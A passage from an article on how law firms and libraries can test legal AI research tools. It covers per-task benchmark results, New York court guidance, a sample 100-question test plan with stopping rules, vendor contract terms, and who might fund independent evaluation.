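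A firm should also look at results for each type of task, because a model's overall score can greatly overstate how well it does the firm's kind of work. On average, the models in the Vals study passed 44.2% of the questions on health law but only 14.9% of those on family law, where the best model passed 24.4%. They passed 20.4% of the questions that required reconciling several authorities, compared with 29.9% of the rest.

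*There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the same problem. Software that looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays scored 0.87 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.77 on patients without a chest drain, who were still waiting for treatment.

### What New York's rules take for granted

Few lawyers have results like these for the tools they use. Williams, who works for the New York courts, studied the state's court rules, policies, ethics guidance and training materials in July 2026 and found repeated calls for such evidence. Legal educators tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has "a known error rate". A state bar report advises legal aid organisations to measure their own error rates, and technology experts quoted in it advise courts to "look for or conduct" independent tests. Yet the bar association's ethics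 committee acknowledges that independent studies and benchmarks aren't available.

According to Williams, legal institutions fill this gap with procedures. They require training, checklists, written policies and human review, or suggest small pilots whose results nobody else sees. They also advise lawyers to consult specialists, who have no better evidence. These measures are easy to document, but they don't show how often a tool fails. Even the court system's official approval of an AI tool means only that it is technologically safe to use, not that it suits a particular task.

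Williams identifies electronic discovery as one part of legal technology that has good evidence. The software sorts a fixed set of documents into relevant and irrelevant ones, and lawyers can label a sample to estimate its error rate. Courts have accepted such measurements for more than a decade. Williams argues that these statistical methods don't work for generated documents because each one is unique. This is true of a single answer, since a lawyer can't tell from a 5% error rate whether the memo on her desk is right. But an evaluator can still test a tool on a sample of similar questions to estimate how often it fails on that type, as Magesh and colleagues did.

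Williams also turns the New York documents into a list of what a proper evaluation system would need. The main requirements are:

| Requirement | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| Results for each task | Report how often a tool fails at that task, not one overall score |
| Comparison | Test tools on the same questions, and against the way lawyers work now |
| Tests on private files | Let a firm run the test on its own documents without exposing client data |
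| Retesting | Repeat the test when the tool, the law or the test data changes |
| Provenance | Record the history of tools and data, so that someone could reconstruct what happened if a court considers sanctions |
| Realistic material | Include scanned pages, very long records, and different languages and jurisdictions |

Tests on private files matter because a public test rarely resembles a particular firm's work. *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models* (2025) covered 140 studies of legal uses and found that most relied on automatic measures borrowed from general language research, which had little connection to the settings where people use the tools. Nobody has yet built the system that Williams describes, so a firm that wants such evidence has to produce much of it itself.

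### A test that a firm or law library could run

A small test works best if it covers one kind of research. Legal Tech Monitor (2025) reported that panellists at the American law librarians' annual meeting recommended testing specific uses with realistic prompts, like those a first-year associate might type. One panellist had taken part in a test in which three law firm librarians put identical questions to three research products, so a useful comparison doesn't require a research department.

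Suppose a firm wants to use a tool for questions about state employment law and will accept serious errors in at most 10% of answers.

| Step | Who does it | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Take 100 questions from closed matters, disguise the clients and update the answers | Two lawyers or librarians | 50 |
| Ask the tool all 100, and a few of them 20 times | One librarian | 5 |
| Grade every answer for correctness, citations and severity | Two graders working separately | 50 |
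| Settle disagreements | One senior lawyer | 8 |
| Plant errors for the review test | One librarian | 5 |
| Check 15 answers each, five of them wrong | Eight lawyers | 40 |
| Research three other questions each without AI | The same eight lawyers | 24 |
| Analyse the results | One lawyer or librarian | 10 |

This comes to 192 hours. Using old research memos saves time because the firm has already done most of the work of finding the answers. Vals AI's lawyers spent about four hours on each of their questions, and at that rate 100 questions would take 400 hours.

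The estimate of eight hours for disagreements is based on the graders differing on a quarter of the answers, the rate Thomson Reuters reports for complex questions. When both graders mark an answer wrong, someone should check that the mistake isn't in the old memo. Asking the same question 20 times, which Thomson Reuters also recommends, shows whether the tool occasionally gives a much worse answer than usual.

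Thomson Reuters suggests testing until the result stops changing much with each new batch. But an evaluator who decides when to stop while watching the score may stop at a lucky moment. It is safer to write the rule down first. For this test, it could be:

- After 30 answers, stop and reject the tool if seven or more are seriously wrong.
- Otherwise, grade all 100. Approve the tool for this task if four or fewer are seriously wrong, and reject it if 16 or more are.
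- If the number is between five and 15, either test more questions or allow the tool only where lawyers will check everything.

A tool with a true serious-error rate of 10% would fail at the first stage less than 3% of the time, and would have about a 2% chance of making four or fewer serious errors in 100 questions. But a good tool, with a true rate of 5%, would be approved less than half the time. With only 100 questions, a firm can identify a bad tool fairly reliably but often can't confirm that a tool is good.

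The review test is even less precise. Eight lawyers who each see five wrong answers make 40 decisions about them, so a catch rate of 60% has a margin of error of at least 15 points either way. The firm can still learn whether its lawyers catch most errors or only a few. To be approved, a tool must also meet the firm's minimum standards for catch rate and time, so it can pass the accuracy test and fail this one.

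A library that can't spare 192 hours could begin with the first 30 questions, which would take about 34 hours. Getting lawyers to take part may be the harder problem. Cindy Guyer, one of the panellists, said her firm, O'Melveny & Myers, had created a billing code so lawyers could record time spent on evaluation.

The approval should lapse when the conditions of the test no longer hold. The firm should retest if:

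- the vendor announces a new model, search system or database
- a court or legislature changes the law that the questions cover
- lawyers want to use the tool for another subject, state or kind of document
- somebody finds a serious error in real work that the test should have revealed
- three months have passed

The last trigger is necessary because a vendor may not announce a change. A retest of thirty questions, half of them new, would reveal a large drop in quality, and the firm could then decide whether to run the whole test. The firm should also repeat the review test from time to time, because lawyers may check less carefully as they get used to the tool, even if the tool stays the same.

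### Contracts, confidentiality and changing products

Before testing a tool, a firm has to read its contract. LexisNexis's *General Terms and Conditions* (2026) forbid customers from using scripts or outside AI agents to query its services without written permission. They also bar outside service providers from using a customer's account, so the firm can't give its password to a testing company. A librarian can still type in 100 questions, but testing 1,000 after every update would be impractical without LexisNexis's permission to automate the queries.

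Automated grading can also conflict with a vendor's terms. LexisNexis lets customers put its materials into an outside AI tool only for incidental use, and only if the tool keeps no data and doesn't train on it. A firm that routinely pasted Lexis's copies of cited cases into an LLM judge might break those terms. Using public copies from CourtListener, where they exist, would avoid the problem.

Thomson Reuters' *General Terms and Conditions* (2023) also require permission for automated downloads and connections, and bar access by third parties. A firm's own contract may differ, and the best time to ask for permission to test is before signing it.

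A free trial may leave out parts of the paid product. Harvey's *Evaluation Terms of Service* (2026), which cover trials of a legal AI product popular with large firms, exclude custom workflows and some research modules. Harvey can also end the trial at any time by giving notice, so a firm should have its questions ready before the trial begins.

Testers outside the company see only the finished answers. Sean Harrington of the University of Oklahoma told the librarians' meeting that vendors regard the systems behind them as their "secret sauce". Williams argues that failure rates measured this way are lower bounds, because some faults don't show in the output. Errors that graders miss also make the measured rate too low. But a deliberately hard set of questions can push it above what lawyers would see in practice, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the measured one.

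Questions from real matters may contain confidential information. Removing the client's name may not be enough if the facts are distinctive. Changing those facts can change the right answer, so a lawyer should recheck it afterwards. The firm should also find out what the vendor does with its prompts. Under Thomson Reuters' *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* (2026), the company can't train generative models on prompts, but it may use prompts and answers for its own evaluations. It promises automated safeguards to exclude sensitive prompts and answers.

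Those evaluations increase the risk that a vendor will see the test questions and fix only those answers. Vals AI has published only five of its 413 questions to keep the rest from leaking. A firm can protect itself by including new questions in every retest. If the tool does much better on the old questions, and the new ones are no harder, the old ones are probably no longer a fair test.

The product may also change during the test. LexisNexis reserves the right to change its services without notice, and Thomson Reuters says its services may change as long as their fundamental nature doesn't. The firm should therefore collect all the answers within a few days, then ask the first ten questions again. If several of the new answers reach different conclusions, the tool may have changed or may just be inconsistent. The questions that the librarian asked 20 times in one sitting help the firm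 tell which, because they show how much the answers vary when the product stays the same.

### Who could pay for testing

If 50 firms each ran the 192-hour test, they would spend 9,600 hours. Vals AI's 413 questions took attorneys about 1,650 hours to write and check, and evaluators can use them to test any number of tools. Sharing the work would take fewer hours, but lawyers shouldn't necessarily trust tests run by the people best able to pay for them.

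Vendors have the money, technical staff and access needed to test their own products, but they also want to sell them. Guha and colleagues point out that a vendor can choose easy questions or report only a flattering average. They give the example of Paxton AI, which advertised accuracy above 94% on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The task was to recognise when one case had explicitly overruled another, and programs that just count words do almost perfectly on it. Thomson Reuters responded to the 33% hallucination rate in the Stanford-led study by citing an internal error rate of 10%, but didn't publish the questions behind it.

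Law firms know what questions lawyers ask, but a firm that discovers which tool is best has an advantage over its rivals and little reason to share what it found. Firms could fund tests together through a consortium, though the largest members would probably steer it towards their own kind of work. Legal aid lawyers and people without lawyers would then have to rely on tests designed for large firms, and might not be able to see the results.

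Courts and bar associations are good candidates to choose the tasks and publish the results because they have a duty to the public and no product to sell, but they mostly lack the expertise to run the tests. For example, the New York courts' AI committee has judges, administrators, lawyers and academics who serve part-time, and Williams considers it suited to issuing guidance rather than producing evidence.

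Universities are more independent than vendors and have both lawyers and computer scientists, but they have less money and often can't get access to the products. Academic journals also reward the first test of a new task much more than the fifth update of an old one, and they usually expect researchers to publish their questions, which makes those questions less useful for later tests.

Guha and colleagues conclude that the best arrangement for evaluation depends on the budget. With a large budget, an independent institution could run the whole evaluation itself. Their model is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that has tested facial recognition systems since 1994. Companies submit their software, and NIST tests it on images the companies haven't seen. Legal research would be harder for a federal agency to test, because the right answer often depends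 on state law and changes with it.

Under the medium-budget proposal, public bodies would choose the tasks, academics would design the tests, law firms would supply money and legal experts, and vendors would give technical help. The small-budget proposal is to fund narrow studies of tools that people use when they can't afford a lawyer, since those users are the least able to judge an answer for themselves.

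The librarians' panel suggested something closer to the SOC 2 reports used in cybersecurity. For those reports, an independent auditor examines a company's controls, and customers can read the findings. Vendors would pay, as they do for security audits, but they shouldn't choose the questions or be able to withdraw after seeing a bad score, as they could in the 2025 Vals study. Harrington expected vendors to agree only under pressure from the largest law firms. Even then, each firm would still need its own review test, because an auditor can't measure how many errors that firm's lawyers will catch.
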